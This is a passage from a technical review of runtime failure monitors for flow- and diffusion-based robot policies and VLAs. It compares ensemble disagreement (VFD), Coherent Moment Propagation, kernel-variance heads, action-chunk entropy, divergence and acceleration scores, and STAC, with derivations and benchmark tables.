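| Real arm | VFD | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Real arm | logpZO | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

VFD's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms, but it detects failures later. On the real arm, its alarms came about halfway through the maximum rollout length, and it missed 40% of failures. VFD leads only slightly on TWA, which accounts for timing, averaging 0.60 over the three settings against 0.59 for logpZO. But logpZO gets much of its credit for early detection by raising alarms so readily that it also flags about half or more of the successful rollouts. VFD is probably the better choice where interruptions do the most harm, and a novelty detector may be better where missed failures do.

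Results also varied a lot between tasks. VFD caught 86% of failures when the task was to put a bowl on a plate, but only 30% when it was to put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it. logpZO did better on the drawer task. VFD caught 38% of failures in Push-T, where the scenes were familiar and the policy failed mainly because it had learned the task poorly.

On LIBERO-Plus, VFD raised false alarms in 34% of successful rollouts, rather than the roughly 10% the threshold rule is designed to allow, because the calibration rollouts contained no changed scenes. Römer and colleagues left out rollouts with changed instructions because the policy succeeded in only 6% of them, so the test doesn't show whether VFD detects when a robot reaches for the wrong object.

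### What a second opinion costs

The next table gives the cost for SmolVLA on the real arm. The policy alone needed 170 milliseconds per chunk.

| Source of disagreement | Flow times | Chunks per score | Balanced accuracy | Added time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two members | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two members | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two members | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
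| One policy and a perturbed copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

Reducing the ensemble from four members to two lowers accuracy by 5 points. This is a larger drop than the correlations across tasks would suggest, since they hardly depended on ensemble size. Most of the other ways to save computation barely affect accuracy. Late flow times carry most of the information, and with four members, using only s = 0.8 did not reduce accuracy.

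This arm executed 15 actions per chunk at 15 actions per second, so it needed a new chunk every second. Even four members, at 421 ms in total, would fit into that second if the computer ran them while the arm was moving.

The method in the last row of the table needs no second training run. Römer and colleagues copy the policy and add random noise to the copy's weights, scaled to the spread of the weights in each part of the network. They draw the noise once and keep it fixed for calibration and testing. Perturbing only the part that generates actions gave an accuracy of at most 0.62, and too much noise in the vision-language part pushed accuracy below chance. They chose the noise levels from a grid, apparently by accuracy on these same rollouts, so 0.68 may be slightly optimistic. Neighbouring noise levels gave 0.66 to 0.68, though, so the result doesn't depend on one particular setting.

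### Uncertainty in the last layer of one policy

The Laplace approximation is a more principled way to get variants of a single policy. It treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell curve over plausible weights. The curve is narrow where changing a weight would quickly increase the training loss, because the data determine that weight well, and wide where the loss is flat. The full calculation is intractable for a large policy, so researchers usually apply the approximation only to the last layer, which turns internal features into a velocity.

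This gives the uncertainty of one velocity, but generating a chunk takes many Euler steps. BayesDiff, a method developed for diffusion models, carries a mean and a variance from step to step. *Coherent Moment Propagation*, a paper from November 2026, proves that BayesDiff's variance shrinks towards zero as the number of steps T increases, so a more accurate solver makes the policy look more certain.

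The cause is easiest to see when the velocity is a single unknown number w, with variance σ², that is constant along the path. One setting of the weights produces the entire chunk, so the finished action is the starting noise plus w, and its variance is σ². BayesDiff in effect draws a fresh w at each step. Each step then contributes a variance of σ²/T², and T steps add up to σ²/T, so with ten steps BayesDiff gives a tenth of the correct variance. Similarly, if a ruler that is 1 mm too long is laid end to end ten times, the total is off by 10 mm, whereas ten different rulers with independent errors of about 1 mm give a total error of only about 3 mm.

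For general velocity fields, the proof bounds BayesDiff's total variance by

$$e^{2L}\,\frac{\bar\sigma^2_{\max}}{T}$$

where L limits how fast the velocity changes with the half-formed chunk, and σ̄²_max limits the variance of the velocity at any one point. BayesDiff does track how the chunk and its velocity vary together, but only through the network's response to a different chunk. It leaves out the fact that the same weights produced both.

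Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP) puts this back. It tracks how far the half-formed chunk x and the weights θ each deviate from their means. Call the chunk's deviation after i steps d_i and the weights' deviation g. To first order, a step of size Δt = 1/T changes d_i as follows:

$$d_{i+1} = \Bigl(I + \Delta t\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\Bigr)\,d_i \;+\; \Bigl(\Delta t\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}\Bigr)\,g$$

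The deviation g has no step index, because the weights stay the same throughout. Write A_i for the bracket in front of d_i and B_i for the bracket in front of g. Let P be the covariance of the chunk, C the covariance between chunk and weights, and Σ the covariance of the weights. Both P and C start at zero, and then

$$C_{i+1} = A_iC_i + B_i\Sigma, \qquad P_{i+1} = A_iP_iA_i^{\top} + A_iC_iB_i^{\top} + B_iC_i^{\top}A_i^{\top} + B_i\Sigma B_i^{\top}$$

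In the single-number example, C_i = iσ²/T, so step i adds (2i + 1)σ²/T² to the variance, and the total over T steps is exactly σ². The general bound also no longer has a factor of 1/T, although an upper bound alone doesn't show that an estimate is right.

The experiments are more convincing on that point. On three tasks from robomimic, another simulated manipulation benchmark, the reference was the spread of chunks over 6,000 draws of the last-layer weights. BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of the reference variance, and CoMP came within 0.2%. BayesDiff also ranked at most 40% of the most and least uncertain observations correctly, and its ranking changed with the number of steps. Engineers could correct for a constant shrinkage by lowering a monitor's threshold, but that would not fix the ranking. CoMP ranked 77% to 93% of these observations correctly.

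This accuracy is relative to the last-layer approximation, which can be poor. The last layer outputs velocities, and the features it receives may no longer contain much information about the instruction or the scene. With the ordinary last layer, the uncertainty of a VLA called π0.5 stayed nearly flat as its instructions became vaguer. CoMP therefore adds the policy's image, language and state embeddings as extra inputs to the last layer, with weights of zero. The actions don't change, but the weights on these inputs are now uncertain too. With this change, the uncertainty rose as the instructions became vaguer.

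### Coherent Moment Propagation as a monitor

The failure-detection experiments in *Coherent Moment Propagation* use the three robomimic tasks, with shifted starting positions, and nine tasks from LIBERO-90. The π0.5 policy had not been trained on these nine and succeeded in 30% to 70% of attempts at each. Twenty rollouts per task set the threshold. CoMP has two versions. CoMP-EKF uses the network's derivatives, and CoMP-UKF runs a set of test points through the network, which also captures some of its curvature.

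On LIBERO-90, CoMP-UKF had the best results of the single-policy methods, with an accuracy of 0.794, a TWA of 0.643 and a mean detection time of 0.474. If the accuracy is balanced accuracy, CoMP-UKF caught roughly 64% of failures and raised false alarms in about 5% of successful rollouts. These rates can be calculated because accuracy minus TWA is half the product of the true positive rate and the mean detection time. CoMP-EKF did worse, probably because its linear approximation was too crude.

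Some of that lead came from the extra inputs. With the ordinary last layer, CoMP-UKF only matched the best competitor, but it stayed ahead on LIBERO-90 when every method had the extra inputs. On robomimic, it did about as well as the best single-policy method. Ensembles of two separately trained policies did better than all the single-policy methods there.

Römer and colleagues also found that two fine-tuned members tracked success much better than one policy paired with a draw from its last-layer approximation. Fitting that approximation took about five hours, compared with half an hour for a round of fine-tuning the second member. They used a simpler version of the approximation that ignores correlations between weights, so the result may not carry over fully to CoMP.

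CoMP saves training and storage but is slow at run time. CoMP-UKF uses twice as many test points as there are values in a chunk, plus one. SmolVLA's chunks have 50 actions of seven numbers each, so every Euler step needs 701 network evaluations, which run as one batch. Computing a score took 3.38 seconds for SmolVLA and 1.85 seconds for π0.5, whose chunks are shorter. All the single-policy methods in the comparison needed at least half a second. Three seconds is too long for a robot that replans once a second, so at present CoMP is better suited to offline uses, such as choosing which demonstrations to add.

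Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, instead train the network to output its own velocity variance, then propagate that variance with a recursion much like BayesDiff's. The argument about shrinking variance seems to apply to this method too. They tested it on image generation, not on robots.

### Distance from the demonstrations

Ensemble members tend to agree where there are many demonstrations, so their disagreement is partly an indirect measure of how well the data cover a situation. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure coverage directly. They attach what they call a kernel-variance head to a trained policy. It compares the policy's internal embedding of the current observation, z, with the embeddings z₁, …, z_N of observations from the demonstrations,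 using a formula from Gaussian processes:

$$k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right), \qquad u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

K holds the similarities among the demonstration embeddings, and k(z, Z) holds the similarities between z and each of them. ℓ sets the distance at which similarity fades, and λ is a small constant. With a single demonstration and λ = 0.001, the formula reduces to 1 − k²/1.001, so the score is 0.001 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Additional nearby demonstrations lower the score further.

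The formula does not use actions. Fitting a head takes one pass of the policy over the stored observations and one matrix factorization, with no training. Keller and colleagues tested two versions. KV-CTX uses averaged image and language embeddings together with the robot's state. KV-DEC uses the action generator's hidden state near the end of the flow, computed from a fixed starting noise.

They repeated the LIBERO-Long experiment with SmolVLA, evaluating it before adding any demonstrations and again after ten rounds. The rank correlation with success was 0.77 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for both KV-DEC and two-policy VFD. The difference between KV-CTX and VFD was well within the uncertainty of three training runs.

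The saving in computation is much clearer. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with KV-CTX, 8.9 with KV-DEC and 38.8 with VFD, so KV-CTX was nearly 50 times faster than VFD. But Keller and colleagues timed the full version of VFD. The shortened version used on running robots adds as little as 32 ms per chunk, so the gap would be smaller in a monitor. KV-CTX would still add very little computation there, because the policy computes the embeddings anyway.

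### Ranking tasks is not ranking rollouts

To examine what a score needs to correlate well with success, Keller and colleagues also tested one that ignores the robot's observations. This score is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of demonstrations of the task in the training data. Its rank correlation with success was 0.82, at least as high as that of every learned score.

The experiment's design explains why. The training data initially contained three of the ten tasks. The policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed the other seven. Any score that separates the two groups of tasks will look well calibrated. Among the nine learned scores compared, those that correlated more strongly with the number of demonstrations almost always correlated more strongly with success too.

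A monitor, by contrast, has to predict which attempts at a single task will fail. When Keller and colleagues ranked starting situations within each task after ten rounds, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.61 for KV-DEC, 0.57 for KV-CTX and 0.55 for VFD, where 0.5 is chance.

These low values partly reflect the benchmark. The standard starting situations within a task differ little, and 44% of the variance in outcomes came from differences between repeated attempts from the same start, which no score computed before the robot moves could predict. The usual LIBERO protocol is therefore a reasonable test of whether a score recognizes uncovered tasks, but a weak test of whether it can rank attempts at one task.

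The criticism applies much more to the correlations in Römer and colleagues' paper than to their alarm results. They calibrated and evaluated the alarms separately for each task, so recognizing an uncovered task would not have helped. VFD could also use everything that happened after the first observation.

The scores also predicted failure better when conditions varied more within a task. Keller and colleagues trained new policies on all ten tasks and then changed the starting observations, for example by rewording the instruction, dimming the light or blacking out the wrist camera. With these changes included, the within-task AUROC for failure rose to 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD. These values are useful, but they depend on which changes the researchers chose.

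### Why unfamiliar need not mean failing

In the same tests, changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79, but there were exceptions that matter for a monitor. Mild image noise raised the score of a head attached to the wrist camera, yet the policy succeeded as often as before. Among the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made the policy fail every time. Some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

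A kernel-variance head can't distinguish these cases, because its formula contains neither actions nor outcomes. A new table texture can raise the score by moving the embedding away from the demonstrations, even if the policy has learned to ignore texture. The score is also low at every stored observation, even if the policy never learned to act properly there. Heads can also miss a change that barely affects the embedding. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 cm, KV-CTX did no better than chance, while a separate head on the robot's state detected every case.

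Separate heads can show which input is unfamiliar, but sometimes only the combination of inputs is unfamiliar. Keller and colleagues gave the policy an instruction from another task, naming objects that were absent from the scene. The instruction and the scene were each familiar, so heads on the separate inputs performed at chance. KV-CTX, KV-DEC and VFD all detected the mismatch, with AUROCs of 0.93 or higher. This is an easier case than an instruction that names a different object on the table. In that harder case, the VLAs in LIBERO-Plus reached for the wrong object.

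In principle, VFD has an advantage over any measure of distance because it compares what the policies would do. If both members have learned to ignore the background, their velocities should still agree when it changes. The LIBERO-Plus results only partly support this. With changed backgrounds, VFD raised false alarms in 40% of successful rollouts, compared with 67% for both novelty detectors. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for kernel-variance heads. Keller and colleagues showed that the heads respond to changes during execution, but did not measure false alarms over whole rollouts or test whether warnings would come before failures.

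## Spread among one policy's action samples

A diffusion or flow policy generates each action chunk from random noise, so a monitor can run the policy many times on the same observation and measure how much the chunks differ. This needs no second policy or training data. A wide spread means that the policy's action is uncertain, but it doesn't show why. Römer and colleagues point out in their work on VFD that the entropy of a single model's output mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

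*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy experiment. A small flow model learned two-dimensional actions for six observations, three with one correct action and three with two. The standard deviation of its samples was 0.08 for a familiar observation with one correct action, 0.75 for a familiar observation with two, and 0.44 for an unfamiliar observation. Any threshold that flags the unfamiliar observation therefore also flags the familiar one with two correct actions, though these are extreme cases that Rao and colleagues picked for display.

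### Narrow spread in the wrong places

A policy can also produce nearly identical samples when it is badly wrong. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position. When they showed it pictures of a cat or a dog, it still produced a motion very close to one from the training data, and with strange images it usually produced the same one or two motions. They measured similarity to the demonstrations rather than spread among samples, but a policy that keeps producing the same motion will have a low spread however strange the image is.

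Spread can also be too narrow in familiar scenes. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started Push-T with the block turned 180° from its target, so that pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise worked equally well. Every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image, but each of ten trained policies still strongly preferred one direction. The preferred direction accounted for 97.6% of rollouts on average, and eight policies never used the other. The sampling procedure did not cause this, since a reference denoiser built directly from the demonstrations turned 256 noise samples into chunks matching 174 different demonstrated ones, while the trained policies' samples matched 2.6 on average.

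*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) found something similar in flow policies. The samples formed single clusters even in states deliberately chosen to be symmetric or ambiguous. Executing the average of 64 samples reduced success only from 97% to 95% in Push-T and from 80% to 76% in the tool-hanging task. If the samples had split between two routes, the average would often have sent the robot between them. Separate clusters of valid actions are therefore probably less common in trained policies than the usual examples suggest, although larger policies do sometimes produce them.

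### Why variance misleads

When a policy's action samples form separate clusters, variance is a poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose the samples place the gripper near +10 cm or −10 cm equally often, with a standard deviation of 1 cm around each position. The overall variance is 10² + 1² = 101 cm². A policy that has not learned where to grasp might produce one broad bell curve with the same variance, so a variance monitor would give both policies the same score.

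The two distributions have different entropies. A bell curve with standard deviation σ has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Each cluster has σ = 1 cm, which gives 1.42 nats. The even choice between two clusters adds ln 2, or 0.69, for a total of about 2.1 nats. The broad curve has σ ≈ 10.05 cm and an entropy of about 3.7 nats. Moving the two clusters further apart would increase the variance but leave the entropy unchanged.

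Entropy reduces the effect of variety but doesn't remove it, because each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds 0.69 nats. The estimation method also matters. Computing the samples' covariance and applying the Gaussian entropy formula gives 3.7 nats in both cases.

### Action-chunk entropy

Action-chunk entropy (ACE), from the FIPER paper, avoids the bell-curve formula by using a histogram. Before deployment, the program finds the range R_d of each position coordinate d in successful calibration rollouts. It then fixes the bin width for that coordinate at αR_d, where α is a fraction that the engineers choose. Each time the policy replans, the program does the following:

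1. It samples a batch of B chunks from the policy and converts them to gripper positions in space.
2. For each future step i in the chunk, it divides each coordinate into bins, which together form a grid of cells.
3. It finds the fraction p of samples in each cell c and computes the entropy of these fractions.
4. It adds up the entropies of all H steps.
5. It adds up the last w of these scores and compares the sum with a threshold.

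In symbols, with h again the execution horizon:

$$\mathrm{ACE}_t = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_{c} p^{\,i}_{c}\,\log_2 p^{\,i}_{c}, \qquad \eta_t = \sum_{k=0}^{w-1}\mathrm{ACE}_{t-kh}$$

With B = 32 samples and H = 8 steps, ACE is 8 if the samples split evenly between two cells at every step, because each step contributes 1 bit. If they spread evenly over 16 cells, each step contributes 4 bits and ACE is 32. With 32 samples, no step can contribute more than 5 bits, so ACE can't exceed 40 however uncertain the policy is.

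Treating the steps separately keeps the batch small, since a histogram over whole chunks would need far too many samples. But it discards the relation between steps. If half the samples are on the left and half on the right at every step, the score is the same whether each sample stays on one side or zigzags between the two. ACE also ignores the hand's orientation and the timing of the grip. Römer and colleagues tried including orientation and saw no improvement.

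Scoring can require considerable computation. Their experiments used 30 to 256 chunks per score. In Push-T, 256 chunks with 100 denoising steps each require 25,600 network evaluations, though a graphics processor can run the batch in parallel. They warn that this computation could be difficult for mobile robots with limited computing power.

No entropy estimate can detect a confident mistake. If all 32 action samples send the robot toward the same wrong object, they fall in the same few cells and ACE is low.

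### Covariance from the velocity field

For a flow policy, some of the spread can be estimated without drawing extra samples. A partly denoised chunk x at flow time s mixes a finished chunk x₁ with noise x₀, so many finished chunks could have produced it. Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* that the covariance of these possible chunks follows from how the velocity changes with x.

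Let m be the mean of the possible finished chunks, given x. The ideal velocity v is the expected value of x₁ − x₀. Since x₀ = (x − s·x₁)/(1 − s), the velocity equals (m − x)/(1 − s), which gives m = x + (1 − s)v. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each finished chunk is

$$p(x_1 \mid x) \;\propto\; p(x_1)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - s\,x_1\|^2}{2(1-s)^2}\right)$$

When the square is multiplied out, x and x₁ occur together only in the term s x·x₁/(1 − s)². For a distribution of this exponential form, the derivative of the mean with respect to x is the covariance times s/(1 − s)². Rearranging, and writing J for the Jacobian of the velocity (the matrix of its derivatives with respect to x), gives

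$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 \mid x) = \frac{(1-s)^2}{s}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x} = \frac{(1-s)^2}{s}\,\bigl[\,I + (1-s)\,J\,\bigr]$$

Adding up the diagonal entries turns this into a single score for a chunk of d numbers:

$$U = \frac{(1-s)^2}{s}\,\bigl[\,d + (1-s)\,\operatorname{div} v\,\bigr]$$

The divergence, div v, is the sum of the diagonal entries of J. It is negative where neighbouring partly generated chunks converge, and stronger convergence gives a lower score. *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) shows that, up to known coefficients, the divergence also measures how widely the velocities of individual training examples scatter around their average.

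A chunk of 350 numbers has a Jacobian J with 122,500 entries, so programs estimate the divergence with Hutchinson's method. They draw a vector ε of random +1s and −1s and compute ε·(Jε). This multiplies each diagonal entry of J by ε_i² = 1 and gives the off-diagonal entries random signs, so their contributions average to zero over many vectors. Automatic differentiation computes Jε without building J. Lv and colleagues, who tested images but not robots, used 64 random vectors for each image, which took 9.2 seconds.

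*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity to π0.5 with 40 vectors. Generating and scoring a chunk took 204 ms, compared with 583 ms for an entropy estimate from 20 sampled chunks and 68 ms for the policy alone. The paper uses the score to decide how many actions to execute, not to detect failures.

### What the covariance score leaves out

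The overall covariance of a policy's actions is the average covariance that remains once x is known, plus the variation in m from one x to another. The score estimates only the remaining covariance around the chunk the policy is generating. The amount of variation between strategies in this estimate depends on the flow time, as the gripper example shows. In the table, one unit of starting noise is 10 cm, and the half-formed action is on its way to +10 cm.

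| | Two narrow clusters | One broad curve |
|---|---|---|
| Overall variance (cm²) | 101 | 101 |
| Entropy (nats) | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Remaining variance at s = 0.5 (cm²) | 43 | 50 |
| Remaining variance at s = 0.9 (cm²) | 0.55 | 1.22 |

At s = 0.5 the action could still end up in either cluster, and the score barely separates the two cases. At s = 0.9 the action can almost never reach the other cluster. However, so little noise is left that even an infinitely broad curve would score only 1.23, so a score taken this late can't distinguish a wide curve from a very wide one.

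Ben-Ami and colleagues chose s = 0.9, where their divergence score agreed best with the sampled entropy. The correlation was 0.88 over the course of a task and 0.80 across the steps within a chunk. When the robot had to put two moka pots on a stove and could start with either, the entropy was far higher than on other tasks, but the divergence score was only modestly higher. They computed the entropy from the samples' covariance, so some of this contrast may come from the bell-curve formula. A histogram such as ACE might have done better.

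The divergence score did rise when Ben-Ami and colleagues moved the objects further from their usual positions and success fell from 99.6% to 10.2%. The rise was clearest at s = 0.5, the earliest flow time they tried. So the score can respond to unfamiliar scenes, but the identity doesn't guarantee that it will. The identity describes the distribution the network has learned, which is itself a guess in an unfamiliar scene. It is also exact only for an ideal velocity field, and with trained networks it can give a negative variance, which Lv and colleagues replace with zero.

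### Bent paths as a failure signal

Rao and colleagues use the same geometry at almost no cost. If the observation determines the chunk completely, m is the same everywhere, and the policy carries every noise sample to it in a straight line at constant velocity. More generally, differentiating v = (m − x)/(1 − s) along the path gives

$$\frac{dv}{ds} = \frac{1}{1-s}\,\frac{dm}{ds}$$

so the velocity changes only when the predicted endpoint moves. Their score, accel, is the total change in velocity over the first p Euler steps, divided by the mean speed:

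$$\mathrm{accel} = \frac{1}{V}\,\sum_{j=2}^{p}\lVert v_j - v_{j-1}\rVert, \qquad V = \text{mean of } \lVert v_1\rVert, \dots, \lVert v_p\rVert$$

The policy computes these velocities anyway. The detector leaves out the end of the path, where dividing by 1 − s magnifies small errors.

Rao and colleagues prove that the expected score grows with the variance of the actions, but only for small spreads and an ideal field. At larger spreads, the score can fall. For a single action with a normal distribution centred on zero, the score over the full path is 3.4 when the standard deviation equals that of the starting noise, and 1.2 when it is ten times as large. Such wide spreads should be rare, because engineers usually scale actions before training. Over 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the full-path score had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.83 with the distance between resampled chunks.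 The score therefore measures roughly what sampling measures, including harmless variety. In an obstacle course, for example, it rose where the robot could pass on either side.

The failure-detection test, from July 2026, covered four VLAs on four LIBERO suites and on 18 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. Each detector fed its score into a running total that grows while the score stays above its usual level. The threshold was set using 50 successful rollouts to give a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the measured rates were close to that. ACE used 32 samples. The table gives the share of failed rollouts that each score detected.

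| Benchmark | Policy | Policy success | accel | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 96.3% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LIBERO | SmolVLA | 80.6% | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| LIBERO | GR00T N1.7 | 68.1% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| LIBERO | VLA-JEPA | 94.1% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| RoboCasa | π0.5 | 77.1% | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| RoboCasa | SmolVLA | 65.6% | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| RoboCasa | GR00T N1.7 | 62.5% | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| RoboCasa | VLA-JEPA | 68.1% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
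| Average | | | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Accel scored higher on average, but about half of its lead comes from SmolVLA on RoboCasa. ACE did better in three of the eight settings, including both with GR00T. Without any labeled failures, accel came close to the 0.68 average of a detector trained on 16 successes and 16 failures. Rao and colleagues suspect that GR00T's poor result on LIBERO is due to too little training, which would leave the velocity field irregular even when nothing is wrong.

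The median alarm came 18 to 34 chunks before the end of a failed rollout, depending on the setting. Failed rollouts generally run until the time limit, so an alarm that comes long before the end can still come after the failure. In the example that Rao and colleagues describe in detail, a pitcher slipped from the gripper at around the 21st chunk, and the alarm came several chunks later.

Most of the missed failures that Rao and colleagues examined were of two kinds. In some, the policy acted confidently on a misunderstanding, such as turning on the wrong burner. In others, it made small errors in precise tasks, such as pressing a microwave button, that barely changed the robot's path. Many false alarms came when the robot paused or needed several attempts before succeeding. Rao and colleagues regard these as real but temporary trouble that the success label hides. For the person who has to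 respond, these alarms still interrupt a rollout that needed no help.

### Noise learned during training

*Flowing with Confidence* (De Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty estimate into the flow model. During training, the method adds random noise to the weights of selected layers, and small helper networks set the size of the noise for each input and flow time. During sampling, it uses formulas to pass a mean and a variance through the layers and records the variance of the velocity at each Euler step. One version of the uncertainty score adds up the standard deviations along the path. This takes one pass through the flow, but the model must be trained with the method, so it can't simply be attached to an existing VLA.

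De Kruiff and colleagues distinguish their score from disagreement between models, although its random weights suggest epistemic uncertainty because an ensemble also represents different plausible weights. They expect the score to be highest where a partly generated sample could still turn into several different results. In a robot policy, these cases would include an ordinary choice between two grasps.

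De Kruiff and colleagues also found that their score follows the size of the divergence regardless of its sign. The sign matters in the covariance identity, where a strongly negative divergence means that the final action is nearly settled, so the two scores could rank the same chunks differently. They tested their score on images and crystal structures, so its value for predicting robot failures is still unknown.

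## Changes between successive action plans

Most policies predict more actions than the robot executes before the next prediction, so successive chunks overlap. With H = 16 and h = 4, the last 12 actions of one chunk cover the same time steps as the first 12 of the next. If the scene develops as it did in the demonstrations, the two sets of actions should be similar. If they keep conflicting, the policy may be failing.

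Comparing action chunks over time may have an advantage over measuring the spread of samples at one moment. When a policy can grasp a bowl in two ways, its samples have a wide spread, but a comparison over time shows no change if the policy still has the same two options at the next decision.

### How STAC compares two batches of samples

Agia and colleagues call their monitor STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. At each decision, the program does the following:

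1. It samples a batch of chunks from the policy, 32 or 256 depending on the task.
2. It takes the H − h steps that this batch shares with the previous one and discards the rest of both batches.
3. It computes a distance between the two batches over the shared steps.
4. It adds the distance to a running total and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

One such distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let x and x′ be samples from the earlier batch and y and y′ samples from the later one, all cut down to the shared steps. Then

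$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\beta}\right)$$

The function k measures similarity, and β sets how quickly that similarity fades with distance. D is zero when samples from different batches are as similar as samples from the same batch.

Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals in successful rollouts, so STAC needs no examples of failure. They used 50 rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for a real task, and manually removed successful rollouts with visible jitter because these would have raised the threshold. They also tried calibrating on the original demonstrations, but false alarms rose sharply, probably because demonstrations don't contain the policy's own small errors.

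### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Suppose a robot has to move around an obstacle, and the chunks overlap in a single number, the gripper's sideways position at one future step. This position is −10 cm if the robot passes on the left and +10 cm if it passes on the right. With β = 100 cm², two samples on the same side have a similarity of 1, and two on opposite sides have a similarity of e⁻⁴, or about 0.018.

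| Earlier batch | Later batch | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All left | All left | 0 |
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.49 |
| All left | All right | 1.96 |

In the third row, the average similarity is 0.509 within the earlier batch, 1 within the later one and 0.509 between them, so D = 0.509 + 1 − 1.018 = 0.49.

A robot that starts undecided, settles on the left and stays there has a total of 0.49. If its samples then switch to the right, the total rises to 2.45, and another switch brings it to 4.42. A threshold of 1 would catch the first switch.

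The second row shows why STAC compares batches. Two single samples from the same even split would land on opposite sides half the time, even though the policy's distribution hasn't changed. The drawback is that if the split stayed even, a robot executing one sample at a time could swerve back and forth while STAC's total stayed at zero. In practice, a first move to the left will often change the observation enough that the policy then favors the left.

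### Erratic failures and steady ones

Agia and colleagues designed STAC to detect erratic failures, in which the policy's planned actions conflict over time and the robot may, for example, collide with its surroundings. They contrast these with failures in which the policy acts consistently but doesn't complete the task. The table gives STAC's results for both kinds. The true positive and true negative rates for the simulated tasks include some unchanged scenes, but the detection times are for changed scenes only.

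| Task | What changed | Failures | TPR | TNR | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box with two arms (simulated) | Size of the box | Mostly erratic | 0.99 | 0.94 | 14.7 s of 24 s |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | Starting pose of the chair | Mostly erratic | 0.80 | 0.90 | 9.8 s |
| Closing a box with two arms (simulated) | Size of the box | Mostly steady | 0.65 | 0.97 | 9.1 s of 24 s |
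| Covering an object with a cloth (simulated) | Position of the object | Steady | 0.12 | 0.93 | 7.7 s of 13 s |

In Push-T tests with T-shaped blocks of unfamiliar sizes and proportions, STAC detected 95% of failures and had a true negative rate above 95%. It was the only method in that comparison with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

The box test shows the value of comparing distributions. A simpler score, the distance from the chunk being executed to the nearest of the new samples, caught every failure but also flagged 73% of the successful rollouts with resized boxes, against 7% for STAC. However, another score ignores time and measures how accurately the policy predicts noise added to its sampled actions. Its overall accuracy on this task was 0.94, close to STAC's 0.96. Push-T therefore provides better evidence for comparing plans over time.

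The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so a single rollout changes either rate by 10 percentage points. It also used another distance, the KL divergence, which performed about as well as MMD in the simulated tasks.

STAC missed 88% of failures in the cloth task because the policy smoothly released the cloth before reaching the object. A score based only on consistency cannot detect a policy that is consistently wrong. In the obstacle example, the total is zero if all the robot's samples lead left into a wall. Agia and colleagues therefore run STAC alongside a vision-language model that checks for lack of progress.

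How often the robot replans also affects how many failures STAC detects. In Push-T, it detected 95% of failures with h = 8, 78% with h = 4 and 61% with h = 2. Agia and colleagues attribute the decline to the scene changing so little in two steps that successive distributions stay similar even when the policy is failing. Replanning more often lets a robot react faster, but it may make this monitor less sensitive.

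Agia notes that the method aims to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them. In the box test with mostly erratic failures, the alarms came on average about 60% of the way to the time limit.

### Weaker results in later tests

Römer and colleagues ran STAC on five tasks when they tested FIPER. The table compares it with ACE, their entropy score.

| Task | STAC TPR | STAC TNR | STAC balanced accuracy | ACE balanced accuracy |
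|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a chair | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Push-T | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Römer and colleagues suspect that STAC counts legitimate choices as inconsistency. When the robot commits to one of several options, its samples narrow from several options to one. In the obstacle example, this adds 0.49 to the total of a good rollout. A task with several such choices, such as stacking three blocks, which allows six arrangements, would add more.

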